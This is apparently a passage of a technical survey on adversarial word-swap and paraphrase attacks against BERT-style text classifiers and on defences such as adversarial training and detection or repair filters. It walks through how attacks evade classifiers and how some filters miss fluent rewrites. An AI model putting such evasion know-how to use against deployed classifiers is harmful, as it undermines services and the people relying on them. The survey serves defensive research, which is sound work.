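Word-swap attacks still had trouble preserving meaning in 2026. *LBA* (2026) presents an attack that uses only the classifier's label and a small number of queries. GPT-4o rated its rewrites of short film reviews at 66.2% for preserving meaning and 38.0% for fluency. Four older attacks did slightly worse on both. A language model's ratings need checking against people's. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, an automatic grammar checker found errors in 17.7% of rewritten texts, while people reported newly introduced errors in 40.6%.

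A large language model can rephrase a whole passage, which avoids the stilted wording of word-by-word replacement. *Q-FAKER* (2025) generates its attacks with a language model and reports that four human evaluators judged them to preserve meaning and read more naturally. This evaluation is about as small as those in the early attack papers.

Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*. They fine-tuned ModernBERT to distinguish true personal stories from invented ones, which it did with 78% accuracy. Several hundred people and Llama 3.3, a language model Meta released in 2024, then rewrote stories that the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence. Each attacker had up to ten attempts and saw the classifier's label and confidence after each one.

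A separate group of 349 raters judged, on a scale of 1 to 5, whether each text followed realistically from a three-sentence summary of the original story. The originals averaged 3.56, Llama's rewrites 3.66 and the human rewrites 3.15. The researchers discarded the 70 worst human rewrites before comparing success rates. Llama made the classifier accept 90.6% of the invented stories as true, compared with 52.7% for the human attackers. It made the classifier label only 4.2% of the true stories as invented, compared with 52.2% for the human attackers.

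For invented stories, then, a language model fooled the classifier about as often as TextFooler did, and raters scored its rewrites as highly as the originals. But the task made it easier to do both. The raters compared each rewrite with a short summary, so they could miss lost details. In one published example, Llama left out the time of a breakfast outing and added a line about "lasting memories". Rephrasing an invented story also doesn't make it true, whereas changing a single word can reverse the opinion in a film review. Pfründer and colleagues tested only one classifier, so the result may not carry over to sentiment or spam.

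They also asked Llama simply to paraphrase the stories, without mentioning deception or a classifier. After one attempt, the classifier accepted 35.4% of the invented stories as true, compared with 53.8% when Llama was told to fool it. Much of the weakness therefore appears without any attack, and someone using a language model only to tidy up their prose could trigger it by accident.

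## Experiments with adversarial training

Adversarial training adds altered inputs to the fine-tuning data. An attack changes training examples to raise the model's loss, and the model then learns from the changed versions with their original labels.

Some adversarial training methods shift the token vectors inside the model, which is quick but produces inputs that don't correspond to any actual text. Others use real word swaps, which are closer to what an attacker does but take longer to find.

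### The worst shift within a small distance

Write X for a text's token vectors, y for its correct label, f_θ for a classifier with parameters θ, and L for the loss. Training on shifted vectors looks for the parameters that solve

min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(X + δ), y) ]

The inner part finds the shift δ, of length at most ε, that raises the loss most. The outer part picks the parameters with the lowest average loss (E) under those worst shifts.

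A tiny classifier makes this concrete. Suppose the text is one token with the vector (0.6, 0.2), and the classifier has weights (1, −1). Its margin is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and it answers "positive" whenever the margin is above zero. The margin falls fastest when the shift points directly against the weights. With ε = 0.3, the worst shift is therefore

δ = −0.3 × (1, −1) / √2 ≈ (−0.212, 0.212)

The vector moves to (0.388, 0.412). The margin drops by 0.3 × √2 ≈ 0.424, to −0.024, and the label flips.

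Changing the direction of the weights to (1, 0) gives a margin of 0.6, and the worst shift reduces it by only 0.3, so no shift of the permitted length changes the label. Doubling the weights to (2, −2) would not help, because it would double both the margin and the amount by which the worst shift reduces it. Adversarial training pushes the parameters towards solutions like (1, 0).

BERT is far from linear, so no formula gives the worst δ. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which climbs the loss in K small steps. Each step moves δ a distance α along the gradient g, and the projection Π pulls it back if it is now longer than ε:

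δ_{t+1} = Π(δ_t + α g_t / ‖g_t‖)

Every step needs a forward and a backward pass through the model, so training takes several times as long as usual.

### How FreeLB reuses the passes

The backward pass that computes the gradient for δ can also produce the gradient for the model's parameters at almost no extra cost. PGD ignores these parameter gradients until it has finished climbing. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, collect them along the way. For each batch of examples, their method does the following:

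1. It starts from a small random δ and an empty running total.
2. It runs the model on X + δ and adds 1/K of the parameter gradient to the total.
3. It uses the same pass to move δ one step uphill, and shortens δ if it exceeds ε.
4. After K rounds of steps 2 and 3, it updates the parameters once, using the total.

Suppose we perturb an input to the tiny classifier in K = 3 steps of size α = 0.1, starting from zero instead of a random point. FreeLB's three passes have margins of 0.400, 0.259 and 0.117. The third step then lowers the margin to −0.024, which flips the label. FreeLB doesn't train on this final point, which is the only one PGD trains on. With the same settings, FreeLB therefore trains on weaker perturbations than PGD.

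Zhu, Cheng and colleagues mainly wanted their adversarial training method, FreeLB, to improve accuracy on ordinary text. It raised BERT-base's overall GLUE score from 78.3 to 79.4, but its SST-2 accuracy only from 93.5% to 93.6%. To test robustness, they shifted the vectors of RoBERTa-large and recorded how far the loss could rise. On RTE, a small set of sentence pairs, FreeLB cut the median worst rise from 0.00051 to 0.00030. This confirms that the training works as intended in vector space, but they ran no attack that rewrites text, so it remains unclear whether the model resists a changed word.

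### What SMART, TAVAT and InfoBERT change

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, compare the model with itself instead of with the correct label. To the ordinary loss they add a penalty

λ max_{‖x̃ − x‖∞ ≤ ε} [ KL(f(x̃) ‖ f(x)) + KL(f(x) ‖ f(x̃)) ]

where KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The penalty grows when a small shift changes the probabilities, even if the label stays the same. A further penalty stops the model's outputs from straying too far, in one update, from a running average of its recent versions.

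SMART takes only one gradient-ascent step per update. It raised BERT-base's accuracy from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE and from 92.9% to 93.0% on SST-2. Either penalty alone produced all or nearly all of the gain on RTE, where accuracy was 70.8% without the smoothness penalty and 71.2% without the other. Jiang and colleagues tested robustness only with RoBERTa-large, whose accuracy rose from 53.7% to 57.1% on a set of sentence pairs that people had written to fool BERT and RoBERTa.

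*TAVAT* (Li and Qiu, 2020) keeps FreeLB's loop but treats tokens individually. FreeLB starts from fresh random noise each time, but a word like "dreadful" probably needs a similar shift in every review, so TAVAT stores the latest shift for each token in the vocabulary and starts from it the next time the token appears. It also allows larger shifts for tokens with larger gradients, whereas FreeLB only limits the overall size of the shift across the whole text.

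Under TextFooler attack on IMDB, BERT trained with TAVAT had an accuracy of 15.8%, compared with 13.6% for ordinary BERT. However, the attack needed 2,093 queries per review instead of 1,134, and it changed 17.3% of the words instead of 6.1%, or about 37 words instead of 13 in a review of average length. Each extra change is another chance to spoil the meaning, so the defence may have helped more than the two-point gain in accuracy suggests. The result needs some caution, because the paper gives TAVAT's clean accuracy on IMDB as 98.9% beside the attack figures and as 95.7% elsewhere. The figures for ordinary BERT are also identical to those that Jin and colleagues published for TextFooler, so the two models may not have faced the same set-up.

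In *InfoBERT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) add two terms based on mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. One term limits how much each token's vector reveals about the exact word behind it. They prove an upper bound on the gap between clean and attacked performance. The bound shrinks as this information decreases, although part of it is a constant that training can't remove.

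The other term selects the words the classifier should rely on. It ranks words by gradient size and excludes both ends of the ranking, because words with very large gradients are easy to attack and those with very small ones are mostly stop words and punctuation. The training then ties the CLS vector more closely to the words in between, for example those ranked between 50% and 80%. This takes a single gradient computation, so InfoBERT takes a third to a half less time to train than FreeLB. It can also be combined with FreeLB.

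For InfoBERT's headline result, Wang and colleagues ran TextFooler on SNLI pairs against an ordinarily trained BERT-large, then gave the same rewrites to a BERT-large trained with InfoBERT. The ordinary model scored 0.0% and the InfoBERT model 36.7%, while accuracy on clean pairs rose from 91.3% to 91.7%. The ordinary model scored zero because the rewrites were the ones that had fooled it. Any model with different parameters would probably get some of them right, even without InfoBERT.

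A fairer comparison uses the rewrites they built to fool RoBERTa, because neither BERT model had been the target:

| Training of BERT-large | Rewrites built against BERT | Rewrites built against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 44.9% |
| InfoBERT | 36.7% | 45.4% |
| FreeLB | 46.6% | 50.5% |
| FreeLB with InfoBERT | 50.8% | 52.6% |

On these, InfoBERT alone adds half a point, FreeLB adds 5.6 points, and the combination adds 7.7, which is a real improvement but much smaller than the one in the first column.

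### Why the permitted shifts can miss every real word

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues argue that an attacker who can shift vectors freely is strictly stronger than one who must use real words. Such an attacker can move a vector in any direction, including to points where there is no word, but only by a distance of up to ε. The nearest substitute word may be farther away than that, in which case the attacker who uses real words can make a change that the other cannot.

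In the tiny classifier, suppose a synonym of the word has the vector (−0.1, 0.2). It lies 0.7 from the word's vector, more than twice the 0.3 allowed in training, so training never tested the classifier there. The retrained weights (1, 0) classify every point within 0.3 correctly, but they give the synonym a margin of −0.1, which flips the label.

SMART is an extreme case because its default ε lets each number in a token's vector change by at most 0.00001. This range would include a substitute word only if all 768 numbers in its vector were within 0.00001 of the original's. Such training can still help if it makes the model smoother over longer distances, but the objective doesn't require this.

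A ball large enough to contain the synonyms also contains many other points. A synonym may lie far away in one direction, and a ball that reaches it extends equally far in all directions, including towards words with the opposite meaning. Training then pushes the model to give the same label to every point in the ball.

Misspellings are a separate problem, because they can change the number of tokens and a shift in a vector cannot.

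### Training on rewritten texts

The direct alternative is to run a word-swap attack on the training texts and add the results to the training set. The obstacle is the amount of computation. A sentence of N words with M substitutes each has (M + 1)^N − 1 possible rewrites, or about 60 million for ten words with five substitutes each. Even a greedy search runs the model many times for each text.

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, built a faster attack, A2T. It ranks words by the size of their gradients, which takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas TextFooler ranks them by deleting one at a time. A2T also checks similarity in meaning with a small DistilBERT model, which needs about a tenth of the memory of TextFooler's sentence encoder. Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took 5,988 seconds with A2T and 17,268 with TextFooler.

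Training starts with one ordinary pass through the data. Before each of three further passes, A2T attacks the current model until it has successful rewrites for 20% of the training set. The model then trains on the originals and the rewrites with equal weight. With 20,000 IMDB reviews in the training set, this means 4,000 rewrites per pass. At the measured speeds, generating them would take roughly 6.7 hours with A2T and 19 with TextFooler, or longer if many attempts fail.

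Yoo and Qi report that adversarial training cut the success rate of the attack used in training by up to 70% and also helped against other attacks. On IMDB and Yelp, the defended BERT correctly labelled over 70% of the rewrites that had fooled the ordinary one. As in the InfoBERT test, however, these rewrites were reused rather than generated anew against the defended model.

Training with substitutes from A2T's synonym vectors could improve clean accuracy, whereas a variant that took them from BERT tended to reduce it. This was probably because some of BERT's substitutes changed the meaning of the text, leaving the added examples with the wrong label.

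Ordinary data augmentation, such as translating a text into German and back, also made models more robust in several cases. Some of the benefit therefore comes from more varied training text. On MR, the smallest dataset, augmentation sometimes made models less robust.

### Training on mixtures of synonyms

Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, keep the speed of gradient methods but replace the ball with a region built from real words. Their method is called ASCC. For each word it takes the vectors v₁, …, v_T of the word and its listed synonyms, and considers every mixture

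v̂ = w₁v₁ + … + w_T v_T, with all wⱼ ≥ 0 and w₁ + … + w_T = 1

These mixtures form the convex hull of the vectors, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. For three synonyms in two dimensions, the hull is a triangle. The hull contains every listed substitute, however far away, without extending equally far in every other direction.

In the tiny classifier, the hull of (0.6, 0.2) and (−0.1, 0.2) is the line segment between them. The search would find that the weights (1, 0) fail at the synonym. Training could then move to weights such as (1, 2), which give margins of 1.0 and 0.3. For a linear classifier, the worst point of a hull is always at a corner, which is a real word. In a deep network, the worst point may be a blend that matches no word, so ASCC penalises evenly weighted mixtures to steer the search towards a single substitute. In one test, adding this penalty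 raised accuracy under a synonym attack from 61.6% to 75.7% and clean accuracy from 80.6% to 82.2%.

Dong and colleagues compared the hull with other regions on IMDB, using two classifiers older than BERT. They ran the genetic attack and PWWS, a greedy synonym attack similar to TextFooler:

| Training | Recurrent network, genetic attack | Recurrent network, PWWS | Convolutional network, genetic attack | Convolutional network, PWWS |
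|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0% | 0.2% | 7.0% | 11.3% |
| Shifts within a ball | 20.1% | 11.7% | 36.7% | 46.2% |
| Box around the synonyms | 64.7% | 59.6% | 75.0% | 69.5% |
| ASCC | 79.0% | 77.1% | 78.2% | 76.2% |

The box is the smallest one with sides parallel to the axes that contains all the synonyms, and it also includes much empty space. Some mathematical guarantees use the same shape. Both regions built from synonyms did much better than the ball, so covering the real substitutes seems to matter more than the exact shape.

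It is less clear whether BERT would gain as much. Its tokeniser may keep one synonym as a single token and split another into three, so there is not always one vector per word to mix. In the tests, the attacker also chooses from the same synonym sets as the defence.

*Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020) also mixes a word's vector with those of its synonyms, but draws the weights at random from a Dirichlet distribution, so they are positive and add up to one. Its experiments use the same two attacks on 1,000 test texts per dataset, again with models that predate BERT. One baseline replaces words with synonyms outright, to test whether mixing improves on ordinary augmentation.

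### What the authors report

The table gives each method's published results before and after the defence. Results in different rows are not comparable because the models, datasets and attacks differ.

| Method | Model and data | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB | BERT-base, SST-2 | 93.5% → 93.6% | No text attack | K passes per update |
| SMART | BERT-base, SST-2 | 92.9% → 93.0% | No text attack | One uphill step per update |
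| TAVAT | BERT-base, IMDB | 95.0% → 95.7% | 13.6% → 15.8% (TextFooler) | About the same as FreeLB |
| InfoBERT | BERT-large, SNLI | 91.3% → 91.7% | 0.0% → 36.7% (reused rewrites) | A third to a half less than FreeLB |
| A2T | BERT-base, IMDB | Can improve | 0% → over 70% (reused rewrites) | About 6 seconds per attacked review |
| ASCC | Recurrent network, IMDB | About 82% with the defence | 1.0% → 79.0% (genetic attack) | Not reported |

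### The trade-off with clean accuracy

None of the vector-shifting methods seems to reduce accuracy on ordinary text. This is surprising because adversarial training for image recognition is known to lower accuracy by as much as 10% to 15% on standard datasets. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance* that the text methods avoid this loss only because their shifts are so small. FreeLB, TAVAT and InfoBERT take three gradient ascent steps by default.

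BERT-base was trained on SST-2 with two adversarial training methods, PGD and FreeLB, at increasing step sizes. As the step size grew, accuracy under attack rose and clean accuracy fell, until training no longer converged. PGD reached higher accuracy under attack than FreeLB but lost more clean accuracy, and it stopped converging at smaller step sizes.

Their explanation starts from an approximation of the loss after k steps:

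L(x + δ₁ + … + δ_k) ≈ L(x) + (1/α)(δ₁² + … + δ_k²)

The first term is the ordinary loss and the rest is the adversarial part, which grows with the steps and begins to dominate. In this approximation, the adversarial part has a total weight of k in PGD but only (k + 1)/2 in FreeLB, or 5 compared with 3 when k = 5. FreeLB's published algorithm gives it even less weight, because it trains on the shifts before each step, while the formula uses those after it. The approximation also assumes small steps, so it is least reliable for the large steps it is meant to explain.

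Their remedy gives each step's shift its own weight. The method adjusts these weights to find the most harmful combination, then trains the classifier on the result. They applied it to PGD, FreeLB and TAVAT, and compared all the versions under TextFooler with the same step size. Training times are for one pass through SST-2 with five uphill steps.

| BERT-base trained with | SST-2, clean | SST-2, attacked | AG News, clean | AG News, attacked | Seconds per pass |
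|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.3% | 8.1% | 91.9% | 20.5% | Not reported |
| SMART | 91.8% | 10.5% | 92.2% | 22.5% | Not reported |
| InfoBERT | 91.7% | 10.9% | 92.0% | 19.2% | Not reported |
| FreeLB | 92.2% | 10.0% | 91.2% | 32.3% | 781 |
| TAVAT | 91.4% | 11.9% | 92.2% | 39.7% | 853 |
| PGD | 89.1% | 13.0% | 90.8% | 37.2% | 902 |
| FreeLB, adaptive | 91.6% | 15.7% | 91.1% | 32.1% | 920 |
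| TAVAT, adaptive | 91.5% | 18.5% | 91.7% | 37.3% | 1,013 |
| PGD, adaptive | 89.0% | 16.1% | 91.1% | 38.7% | 912 |

On SST-2, the adaptive weights help every method and reduce clean accuracy only slightly. TextFooler can still overturn about 80% of the best version's correct predictions, compared with 91% for ordinary BERT.

On AG News, by contrast, TAVAT nearly doubled accuracy under attack without any loss of clean accuracy, and adding the adaptive weights made it slightly worse. On IMDB, ordinary BERT scored 24.5% under TextFooler, and none of the adversarial training methods in the comparison exceeded 27.5%. Flooding-X, which stops the training loss from falling too low, reached 34.5%. Part of BERT's weakness may therefore come from fitting the training data too closely.

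The paper also reports gains on QNLI, a dataset of question-and-sentence pairs, but three of the QNLI figures for TAVAT match its SST-2 figures to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

More steps did not always help either. When Zhu, Liu and colleagues varied the number of steps from two to seven with the total distance fixed, accuracy under attack was highest at five or six. They say the adaptive weights add about 10% to training time, although their own timings range from 1% to 20%. DeBERTa gained little on SST-2, where its accuracy under TextFooler was 12.6% after ordinary training, 14.0% after PGD and 14.5% with the adaptive weights.

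### Why authors' own tests tend to flatter

Testing a defence on rewrites made to fool another model can make it look much stronger. InfoBERT gained 36.7 points on SNLI in such a test. When Zhu, Liu and colleagues ran TextFooler afresh against each defended model, InfoBERT gained 2.8 points on SST-2 and lost 1.3 on AG News. The two tests also differ in datasets and model sizes, but the second is more realistic because a real attacker would search for rewrites that fool the defended model.

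Researchers who propose a defence also choose the attacks used to test it, and they may choose one that resembles the attack they trained on. Yoo and Qi say it is unsurprising that training on an attack protects against that same attack, so they tested others. Those attacks also swap words, so a model that resists them may still be vulnerable to misspellings or whole-sentence paraphrases.

A low query limit would make TAVAT, for example, look more robust than it is, because TAVAT nearly doubled the number of queries that TextFooler needed on IMDB. A test that stopped every attack at 1,500 queries would count many attacks on TAVAT as failures, although they would have succeeded if allowed to run a little longer. Limits on the number of changed words have a similar effect.

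Shared synonym lists may distort results the most. Zhu, Liu and colleagues usually trained without TextFooler's rewrites. When they added them, adaptive PGD's accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler rose from 16.1% to 52.5%. Two other methods that train on such rewrites, SemRoDe and ADPMIXUP, scored 40.2% and 67.9% in the same comparison. Zhu, Liu and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the extra data which replacement words the attack will use. Several attacks use the same lists, so testing with a different attack may not remove the advantage.

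Such training may still be useful, because many attackers will use public tools with public synonym lists. But a score of 67.9% against TextFooler does not show how well the model would resist an attacker who uses a different synonym list or asks a language model for replacements.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues also tested their models on AdvGLUE, a fixed set of adversarial examples that was prepared with help from human annotators and not chosen to suit these defences. On the SST-2 part, ordinary BERT scored 31.3%, PGD 39.1% and adaptive PGD 43.4%. FreeLB scored 30.1% and SMART 23.5%, both below ordinary BERT, although both had gained a little under TextFooler.

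## Experiments with filters that detect or repair altered text

An input filter protects a classifier without retraining it. Some filters only flag suspicious texts, which the service can then reject or pass to a person. Others repair the text, or the vectors that the encoder makes from it, and let the classifier label the result. Mistakes do more harm in a detector, because the service may lose an ordinary review that is flagged, whereas an unnecessary repair is harmless as long as the label stays the same.

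### Correcting the spelling

Pruthi and colleagues found that one-letter misspellings cut BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and they built a filter to correct them. The filter is a small recurrent network that predicts the correct form of each word in a sentence. Its input for each word is the first letter, the last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between. "Beuatiful" and "beautiful" therefore produce the same input, so the filter is largely immune to swaps of inner letters. When a letter is dropped or added, the filter relies on the word's other letters and the surrounding words.

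The network has a vocabulary of 10,000 words and returns "unknown" for any other word. Pruthi and colleagues tried keeping each unknown word as typed, replacing it with the neutral word "a", and passing it to a second network trained on a larger collection of reviews. When they misspelt every longer word in the test sentences, the version with two networks got 6.9% of words wrong. The other two versions got 10.2% and 10.6% wrong, and an open-source spelling checker got 11.2% wrong.

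However, fewer errors do not always mean better protection, because an attacker also benefits from having many different outputs to choose from. Pruthi and colleagues call this the filter's sensitivity. For n altered versions of a sentence, it is the average of

(number of different inputs that reach the classifier) / n

If the filter turns every misspelling of "beautiful" into either "beautiful" or "a", the attacker can get only two versions of the word through to BERT. Each misspelling the filter fails to correct gives BERT a new set of word fragments if the filter leaves unknown words as typed. Replacing unknown words with "a" may therefore protect the classifier better than the filter's error rate suggests.

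With the filter, BERT's accuracy under the most damaging single edit was 88.3% for swaps, 81.1% for drops and 78.0% for additions. Adversarial training on misspellings reached only 69.2%, 63.6% and 50.0% for the same edits. When the attacker could use any type of edit, the filter restored accuracy to 75%.

### Finding and replacing changed words

A spelling filter is not designed to catch correctly spelt synonyms. *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) presents DISP, which handles both misspellings and synonym swaps. One BERT model classifies each token as original or changed. A second BERT model masks each flagged token and estimates the original word's vector from the two tokens on either side. DISP then inserts the word with the nearest vector. The classifier stays unchanged, but each text needs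 an extra pass through BERT and a short pass for every flagged token.

To test DISP, Zhou and colleagues made 50 altered versions of each text and kept one that changed BERT's label, if there was one. When the attack added a letter to words in SST-2 sentences, DISP found 89% of the altered tokens, and 97% of its flags were correct. When the attack replaced words with close neighbours in vector space, DISP found 55% of the changes, and 48% of its flags were correct. On IMDB, the figures for word replacement fell to 21% and 20%. DISP had been trained on the same kinds of edits, so near-synonyms are hard to find even for a detector trained on them.

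Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, use the simpler clue that synonym attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. When the greedy synonym attack PWWS altered IMDB reviews, the replaced words typically occurred about 1,000 times in the training data and their substitutes about 80 times.

Write φ(x) for the natural logarithm of the number of times the word x occurs in the classifier's training data. The filter then works as follows:

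1. It marks every word with φ(x) below a threshold δ.
2. For each marked word, it collects synonyms from the dictionary WordNet and the nearest neighbours from a set of word vectors (six for IMDB, eight for SST-2).
3. It picks the candidate x′ with the highest φ, and makes the replacement if φ(x′) > φ(x).
4. It runs the classifier f on the original text X and the new text X′. If y is the label for X, the score is

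f(X)_y − f(X′)_y

and the filter flags the text if the score exceeds a second threshold, γ.

Mozes and colleagues chose δ by attacking a separate set of texts, and chose γ so that the filter flagged at most 10% of the unaltered texts in that set.

In one example, PWWS changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy". This changed the classifier's label from positive to negative, with a probability of 0.563. The filter turned the two rare words back into "smart" and "sweet", which lowered the probability of "negative" to 0.001 and gave a score of 0.562, the difference between the two probabilities. DISP replaced "impertinent" with "little" and left "odoriferous" in place, but this was enough to restore the positive label.

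These tests used RoBERTa as the classifier. On IMDB reviews, with a false-positive rate of about 9%, frequency-guided substitution caught 76.4% of PWWS attacks and 81.5% of genetic attacks, compared with 66.2% and 70.4% for DISP. PWWS had reduced RoBERTa's accuracy to 41.0%. Frequency-guided substitution raised it to 75.4% and DISP to 68.7%. On SST-2, both filters caught about 57% of genetic attacks. Applying frequency-guided substitution to unaltered texts lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points on IMDB and 1.8 on SST-2.

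### Checking and repairing the encoder's vectors

An attacker can choose common words but still has to move the text's final vector far enough to change the label. Most attacks stop as soon as they succeed, which often leaves the vector in a sparse region between the classes. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) therefore flags texts whose vectors are unusual for their predicted label.

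Their method takes the final vectors of up to 8,000 training texts and compresses each from 768 numbers to 100. For each label k, it fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ_k and covariance Σ_k, leaving out extreme texts that would distort the fit. A new text with label k and compressed vector z then gets the score

−½ (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ_k⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

This score is the negative squared distance from the centre of the class, so a low score is suspicious. Σ_k⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which ordinary texts hardly vary. Fitting takes about 25 seconds and needs no examples of attacks, but the defender needs access to the classifier's internal vectors.

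On IMDB, with 10% of ordinary reviews flagged by mistake, the method caught 96.6% of TextFooler's attacks on BERT, 87.8% of PWWS's and 93.8% of BAE's. On SST-2 it caught only 66.1%, 54.3% and 48.0% respectively. Yoo and colleagues suggest that this is because SST-2's sentences are short.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *DiffuseDef*, repair the vectors instead. They add a small "diffusion" layer between the encoder and the output layer, and train it to predict random noise that they have added to the vectors h of ordinary texts. At noise level t, the noisy vectors are

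h_t = √ᾱ_t h + √(1 − ᾱ_t) ε

where ε is the noise and ᾱ_t shrinks as t grows. To classify a text, DiffuseDef makes ten slightly noisy copies of its vectors, removes the predicted noise in five steps, and averages the results before the output layer picks a label. It treats the attacker's change as if it were more of the same noise.

Li, Zhou and colleagues added this layer to a BERT model trained with FreeLB++, an improved version of FreeLB. They then ran the attacks afresh against the defended model:

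| Dataset | Ordinary BERT, clean | Ordinary BERT, TextFooler | FreeLB++, TextFooler | With DiffuseDef, TextFooler | With DiffuseDef, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 94.4% | 10.2% | 54.7% | 84.5% | 94.8% |
| IMDB | 93.3% | 7.7% | 44.2% | 82.1% | 94.4% |
| QNLI | 90.8% | 21.5% | 45.6% | 66.7% | 90.3% |

Results were similar under BERT-Attack and TextBugger, which mixes misspellings with word swaps. Most of the gain on AG News came from denoising and averaging together. Without averaging, accuracy under TextFooler fell to 64.2%, and without denoising it fell to 57.1%. Without adversarial training, it was still 80.3%.

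With five denoising steps, DiffuseDef uses 267 billion arithmetic operations for a text of 256 tokens, compared with 46 billion for BERT alone. With one step, it uses 96 billion. The number of steps made little difference to robustness when the model averaged ten copies, so one step is probably the better choice.

*Breaking the Adversarial Robustness-Performance Trade-off in Text Classification via Manifold Purification* (Dang and Ma, 2026) combines detection with repair. The system learns where the vectors of ordinary texts lie, identifies vectors outside that region and moves them back by the shortest path. Dang and Ma report better robustness than earlier methods on three datasets, with slight gains in clean accuracy. However, the nearest ordinary texts may belong to the wrong class, especially if the attacker kept editing after the label changed. Moving the vector there would make the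 text look normal without correcting its label.

### Borrowing a detector of replaced tokens

ELECTRA, a relative of BERT, learns during pretraining to detect tokens that another model has replaced with plausible alternatives. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, noticed that the words swapped in by an attack resemble these replacements, so they use ELECTRA as a filter without further training.

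ELECTRA first gives each token a probability of being a replacement. RTD-Guard masks the five tokens with the highest probabilities and runs the classifier on both the original text x and the masked text x^m. If c is the label for x, the score is

(f(x)_c − f(x^m)_c)²

By default, the filter flags a text when the score exceeds 0.09, which means the label's probability has changed by more than 0.3. The idea is that an attack depends on a few chosen words, whereas an ordinary text should keep its label when its oddest words are removed.

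In one news item, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and BERT's label changed from science and technology to world news, with a probability of 0.54. RTD-Guard masked parts of the altered phrase and the word "chief" elsewhere in the text. The probability of science and technology then returned to 0.96, leaving at most 0.04 for world news. The score was therefore at least 0.25, well above the threshold.

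Zhu, Li and colleagues compared seven detectors on BERT, including two that also measure how the prediction changes when words are missing. GradMask masks words with large gradients, and WDR deletes one word at a time. The perplexity filter flags texts that the language model GPT-2 finds improbable. The table shows the share of AG News attacks that each of six detectors caught when 10% of ordinary texts were wrongly flagged, and the total time each took on 2,444 texts. BERT alone took 8.9 seconds.

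| Detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TextFooler, strict limits | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 69.5% | 66.2% | 23.0% | 31.4% | 123.1 |
| Frequency-guided substitution | 82.4% | 91.0% | 65.0% | 64.1% | 78.3 |
| Density estimation | 95.8% | 89.7% | 89.6% | 92.2% | 63.9 |
| WDR | 96.5% | 94.2% | 91.4% | 94.1% | 384.1 |
| GradMask | 95.4% | 90.9% | 90.6% | 99.0% | 168.3 |
| RTD-Guard | 97.5% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 100% | 35.3 |

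RTD-Guard is the most accurate and the fastest of these, though it makes classification take about four times as long. A version with a much smaller ELECTRA model took 28.8 seconds and caught 91% to 96% of the attacks. The filter needs only the classifier's probabilities, so it works with a service that keeps its model private, but it requires an ELECTRA-style model for the language of the text.

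GradMask masks the words with the largest gradients, which in an ordinary review are often the ones that carry the opinion. Masking several of them changes the prediction and causes a false alarm. The words that ELECTRA flags as odd in ordinary text are more often names and connecting words, which matter less to the label.

### Rewriting the whole text

A language model can also restate every input before classification. *Reformulation is All You Need* (2025) applies this to both altered texts and planted triggers, using two prompts. One is to paraphrase each sentence in a neutral tone, keeping the meaning but removing distinctive style, rhetorical flourishes and complex syntax. The other is to reduce each sentence to its main points. Paraphrasing should replace the attacker's odd synonyms with common words and remove triggers that consist of a style or sentence structure. A summary may drop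 an inserted phrase.

The same instructions could remove useful evidence, since much of the opinion in a film review is in its style. A paraphrase will also preserve any change of meaning the attacker introduced. If an attack has changed a "powerful" story to a "pompous" one, an accurate paraphrase will still criticise the story.

The success of ATINTER, a smaller rewriting model from *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, seems to depend on the kind of text. In the comparison by Li, Zhou and colleagues, it raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 10.2% to 68.0% on AG News, but only from 7.7% to 25.0% on IMDB. Accuracy on unaltered text stayed within about a percentage point of ordinary BERT's.

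Rewriting with a large language model is also expensive. In Valdes Gonzalez's comparison, labelling long reviews cost over 30 times as much with a prompted model as with BERT. Rewriting them would probably cost more, because the model must generate a full text instead of a label. A service paying that much could have the language model classify the reviews directly.

### Why fluent rewrites are harder to catch

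Frequency-guided substitution relies on attacks using rare words. The perplexity filter and RTD-Guard rely on words that look out of place, as DISP largely does for word swaps. Better-chosen substitutes weaken the simpler filters. When TextFooler was held to Morris and colleagues' strict limits on meaning and grammar, detection rates on AG News fell from 69.5% to 31.4% for the perplexity filter and from 82.4% to 64.1% for frequency-guided substitution. Both also did badly against BAE, which uses BERT to propose substitutes that fit their context.

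RTD-Guard did not have this problem, probably because ELECTRA was trained on replacements that a language model had chosen to fit the context. But all the attacks it was tested against swapped individual words in human-written text. If a language model rephrases the whole passage, no token may look replaced, and masking the five oddest ones may leave the label unchanged. Zhu, Li and colleagues left out sentence-level attacks because they judged that these seldom succeed and often change the meaning. That judgement now looks dated, since attacks using Llama 3.3 caused a ModernBERT classifier to label 90.6% of invented stories as true.

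Density estimation doesn't depend on the wording, so it might work better on fluent text. It is weak against rewrites whose vectors fall well inside the wrong class, because those vectors resemble the ones for ordinary texts.

### Attackers who know about the filter

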